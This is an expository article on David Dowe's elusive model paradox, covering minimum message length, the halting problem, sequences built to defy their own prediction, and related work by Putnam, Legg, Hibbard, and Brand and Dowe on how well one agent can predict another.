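# David Dowe's elusive model paradox, predictability and free will

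## Where the argument comes from and what it assumes

The elusive model paradox is an argument about a sequence of numbers in which each term is chosen to differ from the one forecast by the best available prediction method. Even the best method therefore fails on this sequence, so no method can always be right. David L. Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, named the paradox and argued that it avoids outright contradiction because of the halting problem, a limit on what computer programs can decide. The paradox bears on Newcomb's paradox and on free will because it raises the question of how well one reasoner can predict another who knows the predictor's methods.

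The argument grew out of statistics. Dowe's publication list on the Monash website, *David Dowe*, includes joint papers from 1992 onwards with Chris Wallace (1933–2004), the Australian computer scientist who originated Minimum Message Length (MML) with David Boulton. MML is a principle for choosing between hypotheses, and Dowe became one of its main developers. He thanks Wallace for training in the method in *Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference* (2008). In 1999 the two published a paper that connected MML with the theory of Turing machines, and the paradox depends on that connection.

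### Minimum Message Length

Wallace and Boulton published the minimum message length (MML) principle in 1968. Dowe recounts in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness* (2010) that Wallace argued as a Bayesian, while Boulton wanted the most concise account of the data, and that they then found the two positions were equivalent.

The equivalence takes a few lines. Write H for a hypothesis and D for the data. Pr(H) is the prior probability of H, before any data come in, and Pr(D|H) is the probability of the data if H is true. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of H in the light of the data:

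Pr(H|D) = Pr(H) · Pr(D|H) / Pr(D)

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the largest product Pr(H) · Pr(D|H). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the largest into the smallest. MML therefore selects the H that minimises

−log Pr(H) − log Pr(D|H)

The first term is the length in bits of a message that states the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data encoded using that hypothesis, which the receiver now knows. A run of n fair coin tosses has 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes, so it takes n bits to state which one came up. More generally, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

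An example with invented priors shows the trade-off between the two. Suppose the data are a string of bits that begins 0101. One hypothesis, with prior probability 1/2, is that a fair coin produces the bits. Another, with prior probability 1/64, is that the bits strictly alternate, starting with 0. The example ignores the other hypotheses, which share the rest of the prior.

| | Fair coin | Strict alternation |
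|---|---|---|
| Stating the hypothesis | 1 bit | 6 bits |
| Encoding 0101 | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Total after 4 bits of data | 5 bits | 6 bits |
| Encoding 16 alternating bits | 16 bits | 0 bits |
| Total after 16 bits of data | 17 bits | 6 bits |

After four bits of data, alternation fits perfectly, but the coin hypothesis still gives the shorter total length. Four bits are too little evidence to offset the extra length of stating the alternation hypothesis. The totals tie at five bits of data, and alternation gives the shorter total from the sixth bit on. By the sixteenth, its total is 11 bits shorter, which amounts to odds of 2¹¹, or 2,048 to 1, in its favour.

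Dowe regards MML as a generalisation of Ockham's razor for this reason. People usually state the razor as a preference for the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. That rule doesn't clearly settle cases where the simpler theory fits worse, as the coin does here, whereas MML compares the total message lengths. Someone has to supply the priors, however, and different priors can change which theory has the shorter total. Where a hypothesis contains a continuous quantity such as an average height, the statistician must also round it to a finite precision, because otherwise Pr(H) is a density and has no message length.

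The paradox requires MML to make a definite choice. The data, the priors and a rule for ties together determine that choice, so anyone who knows all three, including an opponent, can in principle repeat the calculation and learn what MML will choose. Dowe acknowledges that exact MML can be intractable even for fairly simple problems, and practitioners use approximations. This matters little to the paradox, which is about what a method could do in principle.

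### Inference and prediction

Dowe uses "inference" to mean finding the single best explanation of the data, and "prediction" to mean forecasting what comes next. A good forecast often draws on several explanations. In his example of share prices, someone doing inference wants a theory of how the market works, while an investor cares more about whether prices will go up or down, and with what probability.

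Inference and prediction can give different answers. Take the string 0101 again and suppose the two hypotheses in the table are the only ones. Their message lengths of 5 and 6 bits correspond to probabilities of 2/3 for the coin and 1/3 for alternation. Inference selects the coin, which gives a guesser no reason to prefer either 0 or 1 as the next bit. Prediction averages over both hypotheses, so the probability of a 0 is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, and the guesser should say 0. With more data, such as sixteen alternating bits, alternation has nearly all the probability and both approaches predict the same next bit.

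For Dowe the distinction also separates Wallace from Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), the American who first used universal Turing machines for prediction. Dowe (2013), in *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, the proceedings of a memorial conference for Solomonoff, complains that many people confuse the two programmes. Solomonoff combined theories, typically infinitely many, to forecast data, whereas MML selects one theory. The paradox has a version for each approach. Because the two can disagree about the next bit, a sequence that reverses the guesses of one need not reverse those of the other.

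### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer program. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of instructions gives the next state and either a symbol to write or a move to the left or right. Dowe illustrates this with a machine that adds numbers in tally notation. Given 111, a blank and 11, it writes a 1 over the blank, runs to the end and erases one 1, which leaves 11111. The table has at most one instruction for each combination of state and symbol, so the machine is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output.

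A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine. If U is universal and M is any machine, there is a finite string c, the translation program, such that

U(cs) = M(s) for every input s

Once U has read c, it behaves exactly as M would. The length of c depends on U and M but not on s, so a translation program that is long compared with a hundred bits of data is negligible compared with a billion.

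With a universal machine U, MML can treat any regularity that a program can express as a possible hypothesis, which takes it far beyond ordinary statistical models. The first part of the message is a program that sets up U to imitate the hypothesis, without producing any output yet, and the second part makes U write out the data. MML still depends on a prior, because a hypothesis that is short to state on one universal machine may be longer on another. Dowe therefore treats the choice of machine as a Bayesian choice of prior.

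The halting problem is to find one program that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly, in finite time, whether that program would ever stop on that input. Turing's 1936 work shows that no such program exists. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show this. But a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one or never, and no general test can distinguish these cases. A forecaster who wants to consider every program as a hypothesis will therefore meet some that run forever without producing the next bit, and cannot rule them all out beforehand. Dowe follows Solomonoff in calling optimal inference and optimal prediction inherently incomputable.

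In both the handbook chapter and the Solomonoff volume, Dowe writes "Halting problem (or Entscheidungsproblem)", but these are different problems. The Entscheidungsproblem, which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed in 1928, asks for a procedure that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. Turing showed that no such procedure exists by translating questions about machines into first-order formulas. The slip does not affect the paradox, because neither problem has a solution and the paradox uses only the halting problem.

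Dowe also describes the halting problem loosely, as the notion that many calculations never end although we can never know that they won't. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It follows that any fixed and sound system of proof will miss some of the programs that run forever. This is close to what Dowe wants, but weaker, because it doesn't imply that there is a particular program for which nobody could ever discover whether it halts.

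Dowe's game has two players, a generator that produces each bit and a guesser that tries to predict it. Both are universal Turing machines, so each can simulate the other using a finite translation program. Both are also deterministic, so each might be able to work out the other's program from a long enough record of play. In the basic version, Dowe puts no limit on memory or running time. The game also requires every guess to arrive, because the generator cannot reverse a guess that never comes. Dowe resolves the paradox by giving up this requirement, since each machine may always need more time to model the other.

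### From a footnote to a handbook

The paradox first appeared in September 2008, in a footnote to *Foreword re C. S. Wallace* (Dowe, 2008), a 38-page memoir that opened an issue of the *Computer Journal* in Wallace's memory. It was footnote 211 of more than 220. The original version of the paradox uses a sequence of whole numbers in which each new term is one more than the value we would expect from the best inference based on the earlier terms.

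The binary version followed weeks later in *Social Epistemology*, in a 28-page article that grew out of a talk on evidence-based medicine. It takes up one bullet point, on page 455, in a list of uses of MML in the humanities. Each bit in the sequence is now the one that the forecast makes less probable. This is a small change from the integer version, since adding one to a number always turns even into odd or odd into even. Dowe notes that the forecast may come from one inferred model or a combination of several, and claims that the result is "a new non-computable number". He doesn't mention the halting problem there, but he compares the sequence to the plot of a thriller in which the pursuers are always surprised by the next step.

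The fullest version of the argument is in section 7.5 of the handbook chapter, on pages 960 to 963 (the chapter runs from page 901 to page 982). The volume carries a 2010 copyright, but Dowe dates its appearance to June 2011. He sets out the game between generator and guesser, says the halting problem appears to be the only way out, and describes several variants with limited memory or computing time. He also introduces the name "red herring" sequences for the results and suggests they might be useful in encryption. He proposes the paradox as a route to the halting problem that school students could follow. The section contains no formal theorem or proof, and Dowe hedges at the decisive points with phrases such as "would appear to".

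Dowe continued to present the paradox, naming it in the titles of talks in Madrid in January 2011 and in Lebanon that July. It very probably appears again in his 36-page introduction to the Solomonoff volume, which Springer published in 2013. Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, cite pages 16 and 17 of a work by Dowe for the binary version, and of the texts described here, only the 2013 introduction has pages with those numbers.

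Michael Brand was a colleague of Dowe's at Monash, and their joint paper also traces the idea back to before 2008. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven described a contest between a predictor and an agent trying to avoid prediction, and used it to argue that human beings are inherently unpredictable. David Lewis and Jane Richardson answered him with a refutation that, on Brand and Dowe's reading, relies on the halting problem without naming it. Dowe and Solomonoff each arrived at the set-up independently, and Brand and Dowe credit Dowe with being the first to state it in terms of Turing machines. Dowe is therefore partly crediting himself, but the claim is narrow and leaves Scriven the credit for the basic idea. They add that Dowe and Solomonoff, in their more formal work, had in effect reduced the contest to a game for one player, in which the next bit of the sequence is always the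 opposite of the one the guesser names.

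## A sequence that defies its own prediction

In Dowe's original version of the paradox, each new number is one more than the number that the best inference from the earlier terms leads us to expect. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 3. The obvious rule is to add one each time, which makes the expected next term 4, so the sequence continues with 5. In 1, 2, 3, 5, each term from the third on is the sum of the two before it. That rule gives 8, so the next term is 9. (These rules are only illustrations, since what MML would infer from three or four numbers depends on the priors.)

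"One more than the best inference" is a short rule, and a method that can find any rule should find this one, given enough data. But once the method has found it, its prediction already includes the extra one, and the next term is one more than that prediction. A correct prediction would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible, so the method gets the next term wrong however much data it has.

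The binary version flips the predicted bit instead of using addition. After the bits b₁, b₂, …, bᵢ, the method assigns a probability to the next bit being 1. If that probability is above 1/2, the next bit is 0, and if it is below 1/2, the next bit is 1. Anyone who knows the rule can be sure that the next bit is not the one the method predicts.

Dowe introduces the paradox through Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which relies on a mathematical statement that amounts to "This statement is not provable". If the statement were false, it would be provable and hence true, so it must be true and unprovable. This causes no contradiction because a system of proof may leave some truths unproved. The comparison suggests that Dowe's paradox can be resolved similarly, by allowing a method of prediction to leave some questions unanswered.

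### The penalty kick

Dowe also presents the paradox as the game between generator and guesser. He compares the generator to a soccer player taking a penalty, who tries to kick the ball where the goalkeeper won't be, or to a tennis player serving away from the receiver.

His case for the guesser starts from the fact that the generator is a finite deterministic machine. At first the two machines may have different models of the data, but after gigabits of play the programs that translate between the machines are short compared with the data, so the models converge. By then the guesser has observed the generator at length and should be able to "lock in" on its behaviour and guess every later bit correctly.

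But the guesser is also a finite deterministic machine, and the generator has observed it equally well. The generator should therefore be able to learn to predict each guess and output the other bit. Once each machine can predict the other, every guess has to be both right and wrong.

The argument assumes that each machine finishes modelling the other in a finite time. If each tries to do so by full simulation, the generator chooses its next bit by running the guesser's program, which runs the generator's program, which runs the guesser's program again, and so on without end. Neither machine ever produces a bit. Dowe's proposed way out is that each machine can always need more time to complete its model of the other, and it has no general way to test whether more time would help. A goalkeeper can't take more time, because the ball arrives whether or not the goalkeeper has finished thinking.

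In a second form of the game, which Dowe describes as essentially equivalent, the generator and guesser are the same machine. It works out which bit is more probable, outputs the other one and repeats. This form is easier to analyse because it has no regress. The generator outputs the opposite bit after each guess is made, so a guesser that always gives an answer is wrong every time.

### Two guessers small enough to check by hand

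A simple guesser predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 on a tie. The counts start tied, so the guesser predicts 0 and the generator outputs the opposite, 1. Now 1 is more common, so the guesser predicts 1 and the generator outputs 0, which restores the tie. The resulting sequence is 101010…, and the guesser is wrong every time. Yet a Markov model of order 1, which uses only the previous bit, can predict every bit after the first, because each bit is the opposite of the one before.

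The natural fix is a guesser of order 1. It counts how often 0 and 1 have followed the last bit earlier in the sequence and predicts the more common one, again predicting 0 on a tie.

| Bits so far | What followed the same last bit before | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 1101 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11011 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
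| 110110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101100 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence begins 110110011001… and, from the fourth bit on, repeats the block 1100 forever. A guesser of order 2 with the same tie rule makes six mistakes on it, the last at the eighth bit. The sequence that defies the order-2 guesser begins 111011100 and then repeats the block 10111000 forever, which a model of order 3 predicts.

The same thing happens at every order. To defy a guesser of order k, the generator only needs to track the last k bits and, for each of the 2ᵏ possible contexts, whether the counts are tied. These can combine in only finitely many ways, so some combination eventually recurs, and from then on the sequence repeats. A model with a long enough memory can easily predict a repeating sequence, so a sequence that defeats every Markov model has to defy a class of models that keeps growing.

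Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found a way to construct such a sequence in 1992. Krishna (2017) sets out the rule in *Normality of the Ehrenfeucht-Mycielski Sequence*. The sequence starts with 010. Each new bit depends on the longest string at the end of the sequence that has occurred before, and is the opposite of the bit that followed that string's most recent earlier occurrence. In 010, that string is the final 0. A 1 followed the earlier 0, so the next bit is 0. Copying the earlier bit would be a crude form of learning from experience, and flipping it simulates a learner who is always wrong.

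Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that every finite string of bits occurs infinitely often in their sequence. Every context is therefore followed by both 0 and 1 infinitely often, so any Markov model of finite order makes infinitely many errors when predicting the sequence. The rule takes two or three lines to state, but its output is hard to analyse. Kieffer and Szpankowski (2007), in *On the Ehrenfeucht-Mycielski Balance Conjecture*, describe the sequence as seemingly pseudorandom. According to Krishna, the best result on the long-run share of 1s was that it stays between a quarter and three quarters.

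### From the paradox to the halting problem

Dowe asserts that the halting problem follows from the paradox, but he doesn't write out the deduction. One possible deduction starts by assuming that some program, HALT, could decide whether any given program ever stops.

The guesser uses a fixed list of all programs that take no input and print bits, ordered from shortest to longest. Given the bits b₁…bₙ, it works down the list to the first program that prints these n bits and then at least one more, and it guesses that next bit. Without HALT, the guesser could get stuck on a program that prints the first n bits and then runs forever without printing another. With HALT, it can check whether the instruction "run this program until it has printed n + 1 bits, then stop" ever finishes. If not, it moves on to the next program. The search always ends, since the list includes a program that prints b₁…bₙ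 and then a 0.

A generator can run this guesser and print the opposite of every guess. The generator is also a program that takes no input and prints bits, so it is on the list, say in k-th place. Each wrong guess eliminates the program behind it, because that program printed a bit that differs from the sequence. Nothing eliminates the k-th program, so the guesser never looks further down the list and can make at most k − 1 wrong guesses. But the generator makes every guess wrong, including the k-th, which is a contradiction, so HALT cannot exist.

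The proof also shows that the paradox requires a guesser that always answers and eventually learns every computable sequence. A guesser that merely always answers can be wrong forever, as the toy guessers are, without contradiction. HALT would make a guesser that does both possible, and in this sense Dowe is right that the halting problem seems to be the only way out. Hilary Putnam had already used a diagonal argument against universal methods of prediction in the 1960s.

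*Undecidability everywhere?* gives a similar proof, in which an agent passes a description of its own behaviour to a subroutine called PREDICT. It adds that any paradox could in principle be used in such a proof, if it can be expressed formally. Dowe's paradox is therefore one of several ways to prove the theorem.

### Why the sequence that defies unrestricted MML is not computable

Unrestricted MML allows every program as a hypothesis, including programs that only assign probabilities to the bits. Let d be the sequence that defies MML's predictions, and suppose that some program prints d. Stating that program takes a fixed number of bits, c, and the data then add no bits to the message, however long the sequence gets. MML selects the hypothesis with the shortest total message, so the total for any hypothesis it selects is at most c bits.

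At most 2ᶜ hypotheses can qualify, because each must take at most c bits to state and so have a prior probability of at least 2⁻ᶜ, and the priors add up to at most 1. Each time MML selects one, that hypothesis has given the next bit of d a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit to its total message length. No hypothesis can still qualify after more than c such additions. After finitely many steps, MML would therefore have to select a program that prints d, and its prediction would be right. This contradicts the definition of d, so no program prints d.

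Dowe's claim of a new non-computable number is therefore correct for this version, though he gives no proof of it. It does not hold for the approximations that people can run. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that one can view MML as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's incomputable method. If a computable approximation always produces a prediction, the sequence that defies it is also computable.

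### Methods 1 to 4

Dowe gives several such computable constructions. Methods 1 and 2 limit what he calls "memory", meaning the order of the Markov models, and the others limit computing time. All of them output the bit with the lower predicted probability. In the table, i is the number of bits so far, and m(i) is a computable limit that never exceeds i, never decreases and grows without bound. The computable time limit t(i) is always greater than i and strictly increases.

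| Method | Basis of the prediction | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the single best MML Markov model | order at most m(i) |
| 2 | a weighted average of Markov models | order at most i |
| 3 | the single best MML model among all computable functions searched | search time at most t(i) |
| 4(a) | a weighted average of Markov models of order at most i | time t(i) for each model |
| 4(b) | a weighted average of Markov models of order at most i | time t(i) for the whole calculation |

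Every step ends, either because there are finitely many orders to consider or because time runs out. The constructions also need a rule for ties and a default guess for when a search finds nothing in time. Dowe specifies neither, but any fixed choice keeps the sequence computable.

Method 3 uses a clock where the proof used HALT. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* uses the same device to prove a general result. For any computable time limit f, some predictor eventually predicts every opponent that works within f. After n bits, it runs all opposing programs of length n or less for f(n + 1) steps each, discards those that don't match the record of play, and uses the first remaining program to predict the next bit. Reversing its output gives a player that eventually evades every predictor working within f. The time limit avoids the halting problem, but the winning program needs more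 time than the programs it beats.

### What defiance costs the guesser

Log-loss measures how badly a forecaster does. If the forecaster gave probability p to the bit that came up, the loss is −log₂ p bits, which is also the length of that bit in a message encoded with the forecast. A defiant generator always outputs the bit with the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least n bits over n rounds. The encoded message is therefore no shorter than the sequence written out directly, which takes n bits.

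Dowe describes a tipping competition for Australian football that has used this kind of score since 1995. A tipster who gives the winning team a probability of p earns 1 + log₂ p points. Against a defiant generator, no tipster could earn more than zero, and only one who said 1/2 every time would avoid a negative score.

For a guesser that averages over models, there is also a limit on how well any single model in the average can do. Let M be the average, in which each model has a fixed prior weight, and let P be a model with weight w. Each new bit at least halves the probability that M gives to the sequence so far, so

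M(b₁…bₙ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ

Since P contributes w · P(b₁…bₙ) to the average, that product can't be larger than M(b₁…bₙ). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ P(b₁…bₙ) ≥ n − log₂(1/w)

A model with weight 1/64 can therefore save at most 6 bits on the sequence, even if the sequence is a billion bits long. Stating a model of weight w in an MML message takes log₂(1/w) bits, at least as many as the model can save, so the complete message is never shorter than the sequence itself.

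Dowe claims that no Markov model of finite order can compress the sequence produced by Method 1 or Method 2, and this argument shows that the claim holds for Method 2. A model of order k has no full context until k bits have appeared. If it gives both bits a probability of 1/2 until then, leaving it out doesn't change which bit is less probable, so Method 2 behaves like an average over all finite orders from the start. The models also have unknown probabilities that must be estimated. With a uniform prior for each, this raises the possible saving by at most log₂(n + 1) bits for each of the 2ᵏ contexts, so the saving per bit still shrinks to zero.

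The proof doesn't carry over to Method 1, which follows a single best model. An invented example shows why. Hypothesis A predicts a 0 in rounds 1, 4, 7, …, B in rounds 2, 5, 8, … and C in rounds 3, 6, 9, …. Each predicts a 1 in all other rounds and gives probability 2/3 to the bit it predicts. The priors are equal, and ties go to the earlier letter. In round 1 the guesser follows A and guesses 0, so the generator outputs 1. A is now behind, so the guesser follows B in round 2 and C in round 3, guessing 0 and getting a 1 both times. The three hypotheses are then level, and the cycle restarts. The guesser is wrong every time, but the sequence is 1111…, and A encodes every three bits of it in about 2.75 bits.

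This example shows that a guesser can always be wrong while one of its own models keeps compressing the sequence. It is not a counterexample to Method 1, because a real Markov class would include the hypothesis that every bit is 1. Dowe supports the claim by arguing that the construction destroys any structure as soon as it detects it, which is plausible for Method 1 but is not a proof.

### Red herrings and encryption

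Dowe calls the sequences "random" in quotation marks, and they are not algorithmically random. A short program for any of the four methods can print as many bits of the sequence as anyone wants. A billion bits from Method 2 appear incompressible under every Markov model, yet they compress to that program and the number one billion, which sets how many bits to print. Anyone who knows the program and has time to run it can predict every bit.

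A defiant sequence can take an enormous number of steps to print. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies an average over all programs in which a program of length L that takes T steps to print a string has weight 2⁻ᴸ/T. The average is computable, so a generator can defy it, although the paper shows that no algorithm computes it in polynomial time. By the same halving argument, 2⁻ᴸ/T is at most about 2⁻ⁿ for any program that prints the first n bits of the defiant sequence, so T is at least about 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ. A program of 1,000 bits would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to print the first 2,000 bits.

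Dowe suggests that red herring sequences could be useful in encryption, because observers with different resources see different things in them. For example, in the sequence 110110011001…, someone who can fit only first-order Markov models sees something like coin tosses, while someone who can fit second-order models sees a repeating block. A sender could in principle design a sequence so that its intended readers notice a pattern, while others miss it or believe in a different one.

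The suggestion is a few sentences long and includes no key, no procedure for encoding a message and no analysis of an attack. It is weak because secrecy depends on the eavesdropper having less memory or computing time than the intended reader. An eavesdropper who buys a bigger computer, or guesses the short program, can read everything. Modern ciphers instead rely on a secret key and assume that the attacker knows the method.

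Turing described a related idea in 1950, when he said he had written a short program whose future behaviour nobody could work out by observing it, even in a thousand years. Copeland and Proudfoot (2023) examine this statement in *Turing's Wager?* and note that such a program would have natural uses in cryptography. It would have to be unpredictable to every observer who saw only its output, whereas Dowe's sequences are meant to deceive some observers and inform others.

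## How far one agent can model another

A generator that can run the guesser's program and reverse its answer wins every round. Researchers draw different conclusions from this about how well one agent can model another. Hilary Putnam and Shane Legg see it as a limit on every method of prediction, while Bill Hibbard sees a contest that the side with more computing power wins. Researchers studying reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, conclude that agents can predict one another if their predictions are probabilities. These conclusions don't contradict each other mathematically. They differ because the researchers set the guesser different tasks and give its opponent different powers.

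### A limit on every method of prediction

Putnam aimed his 1963 argument at the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. A machine that used the right formula would be, in Putnam's phrase, a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Tom Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reduces the argument to two demands on such a machine. It must be computable, and whenever the data follow a computable pattern, it must from some point on always give the next bit of the pattern a probability above 1/2.

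No machine can meet both demands, because setting each bit to the opposite of what the machine predicts produces a computable pattern that the machine never learns to predict. Dowe's binary construction is the same, but this argument came 45 years earlier and did not use minimum message length (MML).

Carnap thought that Putnam was asking too much. One of Putnam's examples was a law that puts red objects at the prime-numbered positions in a row. As Sterkenburg recounts, Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he would consider only laws of "finite span" (Markov models of finite order), in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. This restriction makes the two demands compatible. A guesser that averages over all finite orders is computable and learns every pattern of finite span, and the sequence that Dowe's Method 2 produces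 to defeat it has no finite span. But such a guesser can't learn the prime-number law, and Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could.

Putnam also thought that working scientists escape his argument, because they can use the earliest proposed theory that still fits the data and will then settle on the true pattern if somebody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg answers that this method has the same problem as Carnap's. If a fixed program proposes the theories, a generator can run that program too and produce data that contradict the scientist's predictions. If the theories come from human imagination, a Bayesian machine can use them too. MML, which also selects one theory at a time, has the same problem.

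Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, are more optimistic. They hold that Solomonoff's method arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. The method learns every computable pattern but isn't itself computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, examines a version by Leonid Levin that comes closer to being computable. Levin admitted all probability assignments that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. The average over this class belongs to the class itself, but this apparent escape from Putnam's argument does not extend to predictions. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and rising estimates of both need not give a rising estimate of the ratio.

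Sterkenburg proves that no program can produce rising estimates of the predictions made by a method that learns every computable pattern. If a program could, a generator could use it to search for a number of further 1s after which the estimate for yet another 1 passes 1/2, output those 1s, and follow them with a 0. The search must succeed, because the method would learn an unbroken run of 1s. Repeating this gives a computable sequence on which the method favours the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable pattern. Unlike Dowe's generator, which contradicts every guess, this one outputs a 0 only after the estimate for another 1 has passed 1/2.

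We can only approximate Levin's predictions, using estimates that eventually converge but may rise and fall on the way, so nobody can tell how close the current estimate is to the final value. Anyone using the method has to decide when to act on an estimate. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable, and a generator can produce output that contradicts its predictions.

Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program can print the defiant sequence by running the guesser's program and reversing its output, which takes only a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the guesser. A guesser that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more itself. If it were much simpler, its defiant sequence would be one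 of those it is supposed to learn.

A guesser of slightly more than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Legg's guesser stores a single number, the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever. In each round it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side and waits only until that many have printed enough bits. The number serves the same purpose as HALT in the earlier proof, but only for these programs, and no program can calculate it from n. Legg also shows that any consistent system of proof has a limit, at around n = 1,000 for reasonable systems, beyond which it cannot prove that any particular guesser learns every sequence up to that complexity.

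Putnam described this limit before Dowe did, and Legg described it more exactly than Dowe. Dowe adds a second learner. His two players have to learn each other's programs from the record of play, whereas Putnam and Legg build the guesser's program into the generator.

### Who can simulate whom

Any guesser that always answers loses every round to some generator, and any generator that always answers loses every round to some guesser, which runs the generator and repeats its bit. This does not imply that a single generator beats every guesser, or that a single guesser beats every generator. Whoever knows the other side's program when writing their own has the advantage.

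Brand and Dowe formalize this as a game in which both players choose a bit at the same time, knowing who won each earlier round. If both must use programs that always halt, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by switching. Picking a program at random before the game doesn't help, because an opponent who knows the odds can store a finite list of programs that covers, say, 99% of the probability, assume the first is being used, and move to the next after each mistake. With 99% probability, the opponent makes only finitely many mistakes. Brand and Dowe compare the game to a contest to name the highest number, which also has no equilibrium.

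The result changes if programs may run forever and an endless run counts as a 0. The guesser then has one strategy that beats every generator. It numbers all programs from 0 and, after d mistakes, runs program d on the record of play and copies its answer. Against a generator that uses program x, it makes at most x mistakes. The generator can't always output the opposite of the guess, because it would have to output a 1 whenever the guesser runs forever, and it has no general way to tell when that happens.

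This apparent reversal of Dowe's paradox depends partly on a definition. When program d runs forever, the guess counts as 0 even though it never arrives. Dowe resolves the paradox by allowing unlimited time, which here makes the guesser win.

Under Hibbard's time limits, every computation finishes, and neither side has an advantage from its role, because either one eventually wins if it has enough extra computing time to simulate all its possible opponents. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. A limit of 2ⁿ steps for the n-th bit exceeds that figure once n exceeds 400. On that estimate, one short program could in principle learn any sequence that anything in the universe can generate, though it would need far more time than the universe provides.

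Hibbard tested whether the same holds for modest programs by running experiments in which predictor and evader each learned the other's behaviour with a lookup table. The tables started at the same size, then grew or shrank as the players won or lost rounds. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and kept them. The rules favour this outcome, since winning a round gives a player a larger table, which helps it win again. Hibbard reports no win rates. More frequent random choices made the game stable. He also suggests that a similar arms race in financial markets may help explain growing income inequality, but experiments with lookup tables are weak evidence for this.

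If resources decide who wins the game between predictor and evader, performance in the game can measure ability. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), Alexander and Hibbard rate a predictor by how fast the running times of evaders can grow while it still learns to predict those evaders.

Dowe has also worked on intelligence tests with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo. Their *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) works towards an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any point. In *Compression and intelligence* (2011), which also mentions the paradox, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das discuss "mindreading" and communication between agents. They argue that two-part MML suits agents with limited resources, especially those that cooperate, better than Solomonoff's averaging does. One plausible reason is that an agent can tell another its single best theory, but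 can't pass on an average over infinitely many. In a contest, relying on a single theory is a weakness, because an opponent who learns it can work out the agent's next guess.

Legg's bound suggests that such a test has to include other agents deliberately. Suppose a test draws its environments at random and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program. An opponent that contains a full simulation of a million-bit agent that has no shorter description has a weight of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the agent will practically never meet it.

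### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A guesser can avoid losing every round by privately flipping a fair coin for each guess. Each guess then has a 1/2 chance of matching the generator's bit, however much computing power the generator has, as long as it can't see the coin before it chooses. Over 10,000 rounds, the guesser can expect about 5,000 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 50. A program that only imitates randomness gives no such guarantee because, as Hibbard points out, an opponent with enough computing power will defeat it.

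No guesser can guarantee that it will guess correctly more than half the time. Legg notes that a generator can simulate a randomising guesser, estimate the probability of each guess and output the less likely bit. This is consistent with Brand and Dowe's result on halting programs, because there the random draw happens once, before the game, and selects a computable strategy, whereas fresh coin flips in every round don't follow any program.

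The coin-flipper learns nothing about the generator, but a forecaster who announces a probability can sometimes do better, even when the announcement changes the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether a public forecast can come true if people react to it. Let x be the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and let f(x) be the result after everyone hears it. The forecast comes true if f(x) = x.

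If f is continuous, such an x always exists. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0, because f(0) can't be negative, and at most 0 at x = 1, because f(1) can't exceed 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some x between 0 and 1, inclusive. For example, suppose a candidate's vote share is 0.85 − 0.5x, because supporters stay home when the polls look good. If a pollster announces 60%, the candidate will get 55%, but an announcement of about 56.7% will be correct.

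Strict defiance escapes this argument because it isn't continuous. Here x is the announced probability of a 1, and f(x) is the probability that the generator then outputs a 1:

f(x) = 1 if x < 1/2, and f(x) = 0 if x > 1/2

Let f(x) be the probability that the next bit is 1 when the announced probability of a 1 is x. Dowe's generator needs a tie rule at exactly 1/2, which makes f(1/2) either 0 or 1. As a result, f(x) never equals x, and every announced probability is wrong. A small change to the generator would allow a correct forecast. If it flipped a fair coin at 1/2, a forecast of 1/2 would be correct. The same forecast would be correct if f fell steeply but continuously, say in a straight line from 1 at x = 0.49 to 0 at x = 0.51. In both cases, the correct forecast is no help in guessing the next bit.

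### Reflective oracles

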